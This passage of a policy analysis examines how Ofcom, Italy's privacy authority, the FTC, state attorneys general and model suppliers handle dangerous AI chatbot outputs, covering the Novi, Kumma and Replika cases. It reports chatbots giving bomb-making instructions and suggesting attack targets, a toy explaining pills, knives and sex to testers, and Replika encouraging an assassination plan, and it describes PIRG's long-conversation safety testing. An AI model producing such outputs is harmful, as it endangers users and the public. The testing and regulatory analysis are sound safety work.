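Ofcom's other chatbot case concerns a much less famous company, Novi Ltd, which runs the AI companion service Joi.com (and has no connection with Nomi). Joi.com had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain in late 2025, and nearly 6.5 million worldwide. Ofcom (2026) opened the investigation on January 15, 2026, to find out whether Novi uses effective age checks to keep children away from pornography, and whether it has kept a written assessment of whether children can access the service.

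Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) relies, a little surprisingly, on section 12 of the Act, which contains the child-safety duties of user-to-user services. Ofcom therefore seems to believe that Joi.com's users can share content with each other. If so, Novi also has duties about any illegal content they share, which could include instructions for a weapon. Ofcom hasn't asked about those duties. The case was still open in June, and no decision appears to have followed.

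Novi could satisfy Ofcom by installing a good age check, and the investigation would not require it to change what its companion tells adults. eSafety's questions to Nomi were just as narrow, but eSafety chose to limit them, whereas Ofcom can regulate most companion apps only if they provide pornography or let users share content.

### The change planned for 2027

In February 2026, the UK government promised to make all AI chatbot providers comply with the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. It took the power to do so in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law in April. According to the law firm CMS, this power lets a minister change the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation. These regulations go before Parliament and are quicker to make than a new Act, but chatbots not already covered by the Online Safety Act will stay outside it until the regulations exist.

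A consultation on those regulations opened on December 8, 2026, and closes on January 26, 2027. The government intends to put the regulations before Parliament later in 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's announcement *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers have already decided to close the gap and are asking how to do it. They propose a new category of AI services that Ofcom would supervise. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and AI tools that act on a user's behalf.

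Once a chatbot is in scope, its provider will have to assess the risk that it produces illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. If the provider doesn't, Ofcom could fine it up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company of five people the limit is £18 million, but Ofcom takes a provider's size into account and would fine it much less.

Ofcom has had some success with risk assessments. It reviewed 104 in 2025 and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, and all 11 sent revised versions or further information. Snapchat's first revision was still inadequate, so Ofcom threatened enforcement, and the company then raised all its risk ratings. Snapchat has lawyers and a British business to protect, which a small chatbot company may not. But for a company with nobody responsible for safety, the assessment might be the first time it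 has written down what its chatbot could do, which would be useful in itself if done honestly.

It is less certain that the new duties would cover bomb-making instructions. According to Reuters, the risks ministers have in mind are terrorist content, fraud, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and anything that encourages users to harm or kill themselves. Suicide instructions clearly fall within that list. Weapons are not listed separately, so bomb-making instructions would most easily be covered as terrorist content. British terrorism law makes some kinds of weapons instruction an offence.

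Nomi's answer to Ciriello, which suggested crowded places in Sydney as targets, would be a fairly promising candidate for coverage under the British regulations. A poison recipe for someone who wants to kill a relative would be a poor candidate because it has nothing to do with terrorism. Australia's standard covers both. The British list gives examples and may not be complete, so the regulations could still cover more. Anyone who wants weapons instructions named in the regulations has until January 26 to tell the government.

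Intent is another difficulty, because content is illegal under the present Act when it amounts to an offence, and many offences depend on what somebody meant. Explaining a fine in May, Ofcom (2026) said that practical information on suicide methods is likely to count as assistance if someone posts it with the intent to assist. It isn't obvious that a chatbot intends anything. Taylor Wessing points out that a service has no duty to act on content that can't meet the definition of illegal content. If the regulations kept the old definition unchanged, a provider could argue that nobody committed an offence when its chatbot gave such instructions. The government is presumably aware of this, since the regulations would otherwise achieve little.

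The government is also considering "targeted exemptions", according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). It could safely exempt a chatbot that only answers questions about train times, but an exemption for small companies would cover the providers least likely to have a filter. It would also be an odd choice, because Ofcom has spent much of its early effort on small services with specific dangers.

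Ofcom would also depend on people outside the company to find the problem. A chatbot talks to one person in private, without the witnesses that a harmful social network post usually has, and DCMS acknowledges that this makes the harm harder for regulators to find. A report of a dangerous output could be Ofcom's first sign that an obscure app needs attention.

### The suicide forum

A provider can be fully covered by the Act and still refuse to cooperate. The best test so far of what Ofcom can do then is a suicide forum run from the United States, which Ofcom does not name to avoid sending anyone there. The forum is not a chatbot, but its provider is small and overseas, so the case shows what Ofcom could do about a companion app in the same position.

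Ofcom had warnings about the forum from coroners, who had cited it in several reports on British deaths, and from bereaved families and survivors, who campaigned for action. Ofcom says more than 130 deaths have been linked to the forum, while Molly Rose Foundation's *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000 after campaign by survivors* puts the number at 164 or more. Ofcom found guides to suicide methods on the forum, some of them years old, and the provider had pinned or reposted many of them.

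The Act's duties on illegal content took effect on March 17, 2025. On April 9 Ofcom opened an investigation into the forum, its first under the new law, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum and its compliance with duties* (2025). The provider repeatedly replied that British rules did not apply to a company in the United States, but on July 1 it began blocking visitors with British internet addresses (a geoblock). The page shown to blocked visitors promoted ways around the block until Ofcom got the provider to remove that material.

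Ofcom accepts geoblocks. In October 2025 it said of services that would rather block British users than protect them, "That is their choice". It also said it would monitor the forum and might reconsider the case's priority. The Molly Rose Foundation later described Ofcom's position that year as a refusal to pursue enforcement at all.

The case picked up again after Samaritans, the charity that runs Britain's best-known crisis helpline, gave Ofcom evidence on November 4 that people in Britain could open a copy of the forum directly at another web address. Ofcom verified this and contacted the provider, and the copy went offline on November 6.

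Two days is very fast for a case that lasted more than a year. It helped that Samaritans was a charity Ofcom already knew, and that Ofcom could check its report by opening a web page, without judging how dangerous the content was. A report of a dangerous output can't be quite so simple, but giving the exact question and the app version makes it easier to check. It may also help to send the report through an organisation Ofcom already knows.

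The formal steps took much longer. Ofcom issued a provisional decision on February 27, 2026, and on May 13 it fined the provider £950,000 for failing to assess its risks, remove illegal content and handle complaints properly. Registered users in Britain could still log in without a VPN. Ofcom gave the provider until May 28 to comply and began preparing to seek a court order blocking the site.

The forum then closed the login route, which left Ofcom with no grounds for going to court. A court can order a block only while a provider is still breaking its duties, and an effective geoblock ends the breach under British law. On July 20, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had exhausted every legal route. It had considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum lifted its geoblock, but the Act doesn't provide for one. It also couldn't go to court over the fine alone, which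 was due on June 12 and was still unpaid.

Most people in Britain can no longer open the forum, and the major search engines have removed their links to it. Ofcom has told internet providers that they may include suicide material in their content filters. Anyone with a VPN can still get in, as can a very small number of registered users for technical reasons. Nothing has changed outside Britain. The radio station LBC had also found that the forum had spread beyond its website into gaming, where blocking the website has no effect.

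### What a resisting company can expect

The unpaid fine is typical. By October 6, 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totaling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 percent of that amount. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Most of the companies are small and foreign, and some deliberately set up in places where company registers reveal little about owners. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more readily because they are more likely to have assets in Britain that bailiffs can seize.

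How the sites responded is a fairer measure, because a fine is meant to change what a company does. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the political website Guido Fawkes, which reported from a parliamentary hearing that four of the sites had blocked access from Britain and three were still running unchanged. Tsai also quotes Preston Byrne, a lawyer who sued Ofcom in an American court over its demands to the message board 4chan. Byrne argues that Ofcom can't enforce the Act in America at all, and supports bills in Congress that would let Americans sue foreign regulators for trying.

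Once the new regulations apply, the company behind a small American companion app could follow the forum's example by ignoring Ofcom's letters, leaving the fine unpaid and eventually blocking British users. Its chatbot could still explain how to make bombs to users elsewhere. Chub AI has already left Australia in much the same way.

An app that charges for subscriptions would be easier to put pressure on than a free forum, because a court can order payment firms to withdraw their services from a provider while a breach continues. It can also order advertisers to withdraw and internet companies to block the provider. The power might extend to a model supplier, since it also provides a service to the app, though no such case seems to have arisen. The app could prevent such an order by blocking users in Britain first.

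Griffiths suggests several changes to the law. Ofcom could ask a court for an order against a site that has stopped its breach but could easily start again, or against one that hasn't paid its fine. A single order could cover copies of a site at new addresses. To get an interim order, which a court can make before an investigation is finished, Ofcom would need only grounds to suspect a breach, instead of having to show that one is likely, as it must now. Because court orders take time, Griffiths also raises the idea of letting Ofcom itself order a provider to act in an emergency.

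### Free expression and the families' case

Ofcom is wary of blocking sites even where it has the power. It said in February that the law sets a high bar for blocking orders, and that it was unlikely to seek them routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. A block cuts off access to everything on a site, including lawful content. Some people come to a suicide forum to describe how they feel to others who won't be shocked, and a block would take that away along with the guides. Byrne objects more broadly, regarding Ofcom's orders to American sites as foreign censorship whatever the sites contain.

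The families can point to the deaths and to a provider that knew about the guides and promoted them. The protection their campaign won depends on that provider's good behaviour, because it can lift its geoblock at any time and Ofcom would then have to show a new breach before going to court. This is a poor arrangement with a company that has already told British visitors how to get round the block and left a second way in.

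The families have the better argument about the forum. The provider has already blocked British readers, so an order that took effect only if the geoblock came down would remove almost nothing they can lawfully reach today. It would also save Ofcom from starting again while people were at risk. The free-expression objection is stronger against the proposal on interim orders, because a court could have a site blocked on a suspicion that later proved wrong.

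It also has more force for a companion app. Almost all of such an app's output is lawful, and many of its users are attached to it, so blocking the whole service over its answers about explosives would be hard to justify if a filter could stop those answers. A court would probably ask whether Ofcom had first ordered the company to install the filter. If the company refused, cutting off its payments would put pressure on the people who made that decision and at least give users some time before they lost their companion.

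## Kumma: a report that reached the model supplier

A British court might be able to order a model supplier to stop serving an app, but the supplier can also do so without a court order. In November 2025, OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, the day after an American consumer group published a report on Kumma, FoloToy's talking teddy bear. By comparison, eSafety took five months from issuing its notices to publishing its findings. But Kumma was back on sale ten days after the suspension, and in March 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's models.

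### How the testers questioned the bear

The consumer group was the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), which has been reporting on dangerous toys for 40 years. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with AI chatbots inside and got three to work. Kumma cost $99 and shipped from China. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model on FoloToy's website.

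Without involving any children, the testers asked each toy where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and brought up sex, drugs and violence. They asked some questions at the start of a conversation and repeated them in longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour. That August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, so a short test could easily have missed the worst answers.

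Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In longer conversations, it explained sexual practices in detail and introduced others that the testers had not mentioned. The testers thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, but they were surprised by how readily the bear continued the conversation.

Most of this would be unremarkable in an app for adults, and it is far less dangerous than the bomb instructions that Ciriello got from Nomi. Kumma probably drew a faster response because it was a teddy bear that talked about sex a few weeks before Christmas. Someone who reports more dangerous answers from an obscure companion app can't count on the same attention.

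PIRG asked OpenAI before publication what it thought of other companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI replied that its usage policies require developers to "keep minors safe" and that it monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues mention no such exchange with FoloToy, or with Mistral, the French company whose model Kumma's owners could also choose. It is unclear whether OpenAI saw any of the bear's answers before the report came out.

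### From the suspension to renewed sales

PIRG published its report on Thursday, November 13. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. PIRG announced the suspension the same day, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but it then stopped selling all its products and promised a company-wide safety audit, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* on the news site Futurism.

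On Monday, November 24, FoloToy said it was gradually resuming sales after "a full week of rigorous review", according to Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that a week seemed "on the short side" but that the real question was whether the toys now did better. The news agency AFP also found the bear on sale, in a story Malay Mail (2025) carried on November 28. The bear was reportedly now using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

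But that week Landymore found that FoloToy's website was offering Kumma's owners two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model (*OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*). This suggested that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access, but neither company would confirm it, so the headline is more definite than the evidence.

When PIRG asked again for a second report in March 2026, OpenAI replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* offers three possible explanations. FoloToy may not have been telling the truth about its models, it may have opened a new account under another name, or it may have been running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, in which case the label on its website was wrong. OpenAI has not explained the discrepancy. Its statement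 is the best evidence available, and it suggests that OpenAI never restored access.

By December 12, PIRG had found that the Kumma bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to Ars Technica. The improvement could be due to a new model, better filters or both.

American politicians also responded, but more slowly. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent FoloToy questions on December 16. FoloToy replied that it limited the range of answers its toys could give to children and that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, tested its products. In a second letter on February 11, published by the US Senate (2026), the senators asked why those safeguards had failed and what FoloToy had changed since. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer authority, a month later, four months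 after OpenAI's suspension. In their letter, also published by the US Senate (2026), they urged it to investigate sellers of AI toys.

### Which model gave which answer

According to PIRG's report, the testers got the advice about knives, pills and matches with the bear on its default setting, GPT-4o, which also produced the sexual conversations. Only the step-by-step explanation of how to light a match came from Mistral Large. Landymore's article on the bear's return instead attributes the advice about knives, pills and matches to the Mistral model.

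OpenAI's suspension could therefore stop most of what PIRG had found, but not the answer that came closest to an instruction. An owner who had already switched the bear to Mistral could still have received that answer. Stopping sales didn't prevent this either, because it didn't affect bears already sold. The suspension did affect those that still used OpenAI's model, because the toy has to contact the supplier for every answer.

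Another toy in the test suggests that the model was only part of the problem. Curio's talking rocket, called Grok but unrelated to xAI's chatbot, seems to rely partly on OpenAI too, because Curio's privacy policy names OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data. The rocket refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations, so Curio evidently had better safeguards around its model. FoloToy could have added similar ones, and they would have worked whichever model the owner picked. A company that loses its supplier has to find another model, but it can do so without adding safeguards.

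### How a supplier cuts off an app

A developer who wants to use a supplier's model opens an account and receives a key, a code that the app sends with every request. When a child talks to the bear, the words travel over the internet to the supplier's computers, which send back an answer. To suspend the developer, the supplier stops accepting requests from that account. This takes effect immediately and worldwide, so it doesn't matter that the testers were in the United States and the toymaker in Singapore. The supplier can also act against a standalone chatbot, which Ofcom can't.

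The supplier's usage policies can give it grounds to act. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025), that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. The rule it cited prohibits any use of its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". A report on the companion app that gave the bomb instructions should cite OpenAI's rule on weapons instead, since the app's users may all be adults.

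Suppliers' rules differ, and some breaches are easy to prove. Google bars developers from using its models in any service aimed at people under 18 or that they are likely to use, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. A talking toy for five-year-olds that runs on Google's Gemini breaks that rule even if it has never given a bad answer. OpenAI allows such toys but makes the toymaker responsible for keeping children safe. Anthropic told NBC News that developers must have age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that they are talking to an AI.

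The weakness of a ban is that the developer may be able to open another account. For its March report, PIRG tried to sign up as a developer with five suppliers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG still got access to Anthropic's platform, and built a simulated teddy bear there and on two of the other platforms in less than 15 minutes each.

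NBC News found a further gap at Anthropic. Organisations that sign up must agree to extra terms on products for minors, but developers who describe themselves as individuals never see those terms. A company of five people could easily sign up as an individual, perhaps without meaning to avoid them.

Suppliers also watch for misuse themselves. OpenAI says it runs classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, to help prevent harm to minors. OpenAI acted on Kumma only after PIRG's report, whatever its classifiers had detected. Classifiers may have particular trouble with a product like this, because talk about matches or kitchen knives looks innocent without any sign that the user is four.

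PIRG had an advantage over an ordinary user because companies tend to answer an organisation that is about to publish. A private person has to use the supplier's support or abuse contact, and may get only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper did from xAI. It should help to state in the first line that the report concerns a customer's app. Otherwise staff may think it is about the supplier's own chatbot and test that instead, where the problem may not appear.

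The report also needs to include the name of the app, the company behind it, the policy the app breaks, and the exact time and time zone of the conversation. If the supplier keeps logs, the time and a harmless sentence from the conversation may be enough to find the developer's account, even if the developer registered under another name.

### Finding out which model an app uses

This only works if the report reaches the right supplier. FoloToy made the supplier unusually easy to identify by letting customers choose the model from a list. For the other toys, PIRG had to infer the supplier from several sources, none of which was conclusive.

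| Where to look | What PIRG found | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The product's settings | Kumma's website listed the available models | The company may list a model it has lost access to |
| The privacy policy | Curio named OpenAI and Perplexity as companies that may receive children's data | It doesn't show which model writes the answers |
| The company's product pages | Miko, which makes a toy robot, wrote that another of its robots ran "GPT" | The name is vague, and the page is about a different product |
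| A supplier's own publicity | A Google case study implied that Gemini helps provide Miko's safeguards | The supplier may provide only part of the system |

Sellers' claims about which AI models their toys use are not very reliable. PIRG found over 20 toys sold online with claims that they used OpenAI's models, and five with claims that they used Google's. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, and some claimed to use both companies' models. A seller may hope that a famous name will help sell a cheap toy. Asking the chatbot which model it runs on is no more reliable, because its developer can tell it to give any name and models often get this wrong.

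Even a supplier may not know straight away whether a company is its customer. When another toymaker, Alilo, was criticized in December, OpenAI told Ars Technica that it was investigating whether Alilo was using its service. Cross suggested to Landymore that suppliers keep a list of everyone who has said they want to make a product for children. That would help with toys, though a company that intends to break the rules would presumably not tell the supplier its plans.

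A reporter who isn't sure which company supplies the model can write to every plausible supplier. A wrong guess takes a little time, and the app's actual supplier can check its own records.

### Apps that no supplier can cut off

Some companion apps have no such supplier. Chub AI's answers to eSafety's notices showed that it ran only community fine-tunes. By contrast, two thirds of Nomi's models were "commercial baseline models", which eSafety defines as the original, unmodified versions that their creators released commercially.

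This kind of report therefore won't work for Chub AI, which has no account that the makers of the fine-tunes could suspend. Someone who gets dangerous answers from Chub AI would do better to find the company that rents it servers and report them there.

Nomi looks more promising, but two thirds of its models is probably the most that suppliers could withdraw. eSafety's definition seems to include open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which Meta couldn't switch off if Nomi ran them itself. Even if suppliers ran all of Nomi's commercial models and withdrew them, a third of its models would remain, including the proprietary one on which Nomi did not check users' messages for self-harm. Nomi could move its users to the remaining models the same day.

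The figures also count models, not conversations. One model might answer nearly all of Nomi's users, so losing a single supplier could hurt the company far more or far less than the proportions suggest.

### A fast decision without an independent appeal

An app that loses its model supplier can switch to another, which is the obvious objection to relying on suppliers. FoloToy already offered a second supplier's model before the first one suspended it. A forced change of model can still help. The bear gave better answers when it returned, and a company that has publicly lost one supplier has a reason to be careful with the next. The damage to FoloToy's reputation probably had as much effect as the suspension itself, and a little-known app has less reputation to lose. But if such an app depends on one model, even a short suspension could take it offline, which gives its developer a strong reason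 to answer the supplier's emails.

The way OpenAI made the decision is more worrying. It could suspend FoloToy under its own policy, whereas eSafety has to persuade the Federal Court before it can fine a company. OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension, and FoloToy couldn't appeal to an independent body without suing. A mistaken or malicious report could get an innocent developer suspended in the same way, and most small companies couldn't afford to fight it.

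A sudden shutdown can also harm users. PIRG warns parents about Moxie, an $800 companion robot whose maker closed when it lost its funding, leaving children without a companion they had grown attached to. A supplier that cuts off a companion app could have the same effect on thousands of lonely adults at once, including some who are thinking about suicide.

Suppliers also have business interests. In 2025 OpenAI announced a partnership with Mattel, the company behind Barbie, and Landymore asks whether OpenAI would be as willing to cut off a partner of that size. OpenAI loses very little by dropping a small toymaker. Suppliers are therefore more useful against small providers than against large ones, but the companies least able to defend themselves are also the most likely to lose access.

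For instructions on bombs, poisons or suicide, the case for suspending access first and discussing it afterwards is still strong, because a few more days of the same answers could lead to a death, while a few days' suspension would cost the developer some money. The case is weaker for an answer about where people keep their knives. A warning and a short deadline would probably have been enough for that. In both cases, the supplier could tell the developer which rule it broke and what it has to fix to get its access back, which would give the developer a reason to build a filter instead of looking for another model.

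Whoever makes a report also has to check what happened afterwards, because a supplier may not announce that it has acted, let alone that it has reversed a decision. PIRG tested the bear again in December and questioned OpenAI again in March. Without those checks, the last public news would have been that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access.

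## Replika: one app before a court, a privacy authority and a consumer agency

OpenAI could cut off Kumma because the bear's answers came from OpenAI's computers. It probably couldn't have done the same to Replika, because the app's maker, a San Francisco startup called Luka, told Italy's privacy authority in 2023 that it had designed its own models. Replika launched in 2017 as one of the first companion apps and has millions of users. An English court, the Italian authority and American consumer protection enforcers have all received evidence about it, and each dealt with a different part of the problem.

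### The prosecution of Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

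Chail pleaded guilty to three offences, including an attempt to injure or alarm the sovereign under the Treason Act 1842. The judge had to decide how far mental illness reduced Chail's responsibility, and the messages were part of the evidence on that question. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) goes through them almost day by day.

Chail had the idea before he joined Replika on December 2, 2021. He formed the plan early that year, looked for a gun on the dark web and bought the crossbow on November 9. On December 5 he told the chatbot that he was an assassin, and on December 17 he told it that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On December 22 he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right.

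Within three weeks, the chatbot had both encouraged Chail and told him that his purpose was to live. He later told the police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the encouragement might have mattered. Chail's treating psychiatrist considered him particularly vulnerable to it because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. The other, the prosecution's psychiatrist, doubted that he was psychotic at all but thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard did not decide how much difference the encouragement had made. He concluded that Chail believed that an angel was communicating with him through the chatbot and that he and the angel would be together after his death. He sentenced Chail to nine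 years, starting in a high-security psychiatric hospital.

Hilliard's remarks don't mention Luka, its safeguards or whether anyone there could have seen the messages. A sentencing judge deals with the person who committed the crime, and whether a company can be criminally liable for what its chatbot tells people is a separate question. The prosecution took 21 months from arrest to sentence and led to no order affecting the app.

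The messages would have made a strong threat report because they identified the target eight days before Chail climbed into the castle grounds, and the police could have acted on that. They are much weaker as an output report because Hilliard describes mostly affection and reassurance. The closest thing to practical help is in Chail's journal, where he wrote that Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle.

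### Italy's emergency order

On February 2, 2023, the day before Chail entered his guilty pleas, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Nothing suggests that the two events were connected. The Garante had opened the case on its own initiative after press reports about Replika and some preliminary checks, according to its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The decision gives no dates for the reports or the checks, so it is unclear how long the Garante took to act on them. But its president adopted the order as an emergency measure, before the full investigation.

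The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no rule against dangerous answers, but it requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for everything it does with personal data. An authority can restrict or ban the processing if the company may be breaking the rules. A companion chatbot has to process messages to reply to them, and the messages are full of personal data, so a ban on processing stops the chatbot from working. Luka blocked both the app and the website in Italy.

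The Garante had several grounds for its order. Luka's privacy policy did not state a legal basis for each use of data. Luka said it relied on its contract with users, but the Garante ruled out a contract as the basis for processing children's data. The app did not check users' ages, either at registration or during conversations. Finally, the Garante objected to some of the chatbot's answers, which it thought conflicted with the extra protection due to children and vulnerable people.

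On June 22, less than five months later, the Garante agreed to suspend the order on six conditions. Luka replied in July that it had met all six and that the changes would apply in Italy once the service resumed there.

| Condition | What Luka said it had done |
|---|---|
| Show users an updated privacy policy before they register | Added the new policy to the registration process |
| Ask for users' age on every registration page | Added an age gate to every registration page |
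| Stop children from trying again with a different birth date | Blocked another attempt for 24 hours on the same account or browser |
| Let users see, correct and delete their data, or object to its use | Provided a simple way to do this |
| Plan how to keep out under-18s | Made users who said they were under 18 go through the age gate again |
| Plan how users can flag inappropriate answers so that the chatbot doesn't repeat them | Let users mark individual answers as inappropriate |

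A child could get past most of these conditions by entering a false birth date. Only the last one deals directly with the chatbot's answers, and it relies on users to flag them. Someone upset by the chatbot may do that, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to flag an answer that helps them.

Luka also offered changes beyond the six conditions. It closed sexual conversations to new users and promised to end them for everyone in Italy. In March 2023 it told the Garante that it was creating a trust and safety programme to keep the chatbot out of offensive or harmful conversations. A privacy order can evidently affect what a chatbot tells people if the company is worried enough about staying blocked.

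### The fine and what it left out

The Garante fined Luka €5 million on April 10, 2025, 26 months after the emergency order. Its press release announcing the fine that May, *AI*, confirms that as of February 2023 Luka had not identified its legal bases, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way of checking users' ages. Tests showed that the age checks Luka had since added were still deficient in several respects. The Garante ordered the company to comply and opened a new investigation into how it trained the model behind Replika.

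Luka did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the fine, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The Garante lists an appeal against the decision as pending, so the fine may not stand.

Dangerous answers had helped to justify the emergency order, but the Garante did not include them among the breaches it announced. EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the board of Europe's data-protection authorities, lists the GDPR articles that Luka infringed, which cover lawful and transparent processing, collecting no more data than necessary, and building data protection into a product's design. Luka could comply with all of them while Replika explained to adults how to build a bomb. Chail was 19, so even a perfect age check would have let him in.

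The GDPR is more useful when a dangerous answer draws on what the app knows about its user. If a companion app remembers that someone is depressed and then urges them to kill themselves, it has used health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other information. Luka told the Garante that users who volunteer such details have explicitly consented to their processing. That is a weak argument if the user only wanted comfort. A report to a data-protection authority about suicide instructions should therefore describe what the user had told the app beforehand. A report about bomb instructions will usually have to rely on poor or missing age checks.

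The Italian approach still has two advantages over most of the others. First, the Garante could have the service stopped before it had finished investigating, whereas Ofcom has to ask a court before it can block a site. Second, a company based outside Europe has little protection from it. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. Luka argued that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, which could have moved the case to the Dutch regulator, but the Garante decided it anyway. A five-person company with no office in the EU can't make that argument, so any national authority can act against it.

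The order's drawback was that it cut off every user in Italy, including adults who had done nothing wrong and may have depended on their companions. The conditions for restoring access were mostly about paperwork and birth dates. An authority concerned about a chatbot's dangerous answers would do better to require a filter, but the GDPR gives it no obvious way to do that when the answers contain nobody's personal data.

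### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

Consumer law covers more of what a chatbot does. On January 28, 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and Tech Justice Law Project asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Luka. According to Encode, they relied on the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. These tests are decades older than chatbots, but they apply whatever technology a business uses, so the FTC doesn't need an AI law. When it announced a group of cases against businesses that used or sold AI, including one that had claimed to sell an "AI lawyer",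 the FTC stated that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The ban on unfair and deceptive practices also applies to companies of any size, while some newer laws on online services and AI only cover those with a minimum number of users or employees.

Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) accuses Luka of advertising Replika by promising therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstating research, and using testimonials from people who did not exist. The complaint also covers the product's design, which the groups say makes users emotionally dependent on it. In one example, reported by Chow (2025) in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, the chatbot sends a blurred "romantic" picture, and a user who clicks on it is asked to buy a premium subscription.

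The complaint is about dependence and money, and the groups' summary of it doesn't mention instructions for weapons or suicide. The same law could also cover such instructions, more easily in some cases than in others. If a company advertises its app as safe for teenagers and the app then explains bomb-making to them, the company has misled its customers, and a user can show this with the advertisement and a screenshot. Suicide instructions also fit the test for unfairness, because the person at risk is the consumer.

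Giving a user bomb instructions is harder to call unfair, because the user asked for them and the people a bomb would hurt may never have heard of the app. A report to a consumer authority is therefore stronger if it cites promises the company has made about safety, filters or suitable ages. A small company that has made no such promises is harder to accuse of deception.

Chow doubted that the FTC would take up the complaint. Its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued in 2024 that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". No action against Luka appears to have followed. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect young people and chose seven companies to question. Tech Justice Law Project (2025) welcomed this as a request for information from "the biggest AI companies", a group that would not normally include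 Luka.

Even if the law has no size threshold, an agency with limited staff will choose whom to investigate. Anyone can ask the FTC to investigate, as the three groups did, but it doesn't have to. It would have good reasons to start with the companies that reach the most children, so the result for a small app may be much the same as if the law exempted it.

### Letters from state attorneys general

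Every American state also has its own law against unfair or deceptive practices, which the state's attorney general usually enforces. A report about a small app could therefore go to dozens of other offices, which have paid more attention to small companies than the FTC has.

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen recipients in the AI industry about chatbots' sexual conversations with children. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states* lists Luka, Nomi and Chai among them, alongside Google, Apple and Microsoft. Many of the same officials signed a second letter on December 9, warning that chatbots' answers might already be breaking state laws, including those on defective products, unfair or deceptive practices, and children's privacy (Attorneys General, 2025). They also suggested that developers might be criminally liable when a chatbot encourages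 a crime.

The second letter is addressed to Luka and Replika as if they were separate companies, each with its own San Francisco address. This harmless mistake suggests how hard it can be, even for a group of state law offices, to work out who is behind an app.

The letter's sixteen requests include testing models before release, naming executives responsible for dangerous outputs, allowing outside audits, and recalling products that companies can't control. They also include responding quickly to the most serious outputs, for example within 24 hours, setting up clear complaint channels, and checking that these channels work. The last two would have helped Nowatzki, whose last message to Nomi went unanswered.

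The full list would be a heavy burden for a company like Nomi, with seven people and no safety staff. But a tested complaints address and a deadline for replying would cost very little, and would probably help more than an audit the company couldn't afford.

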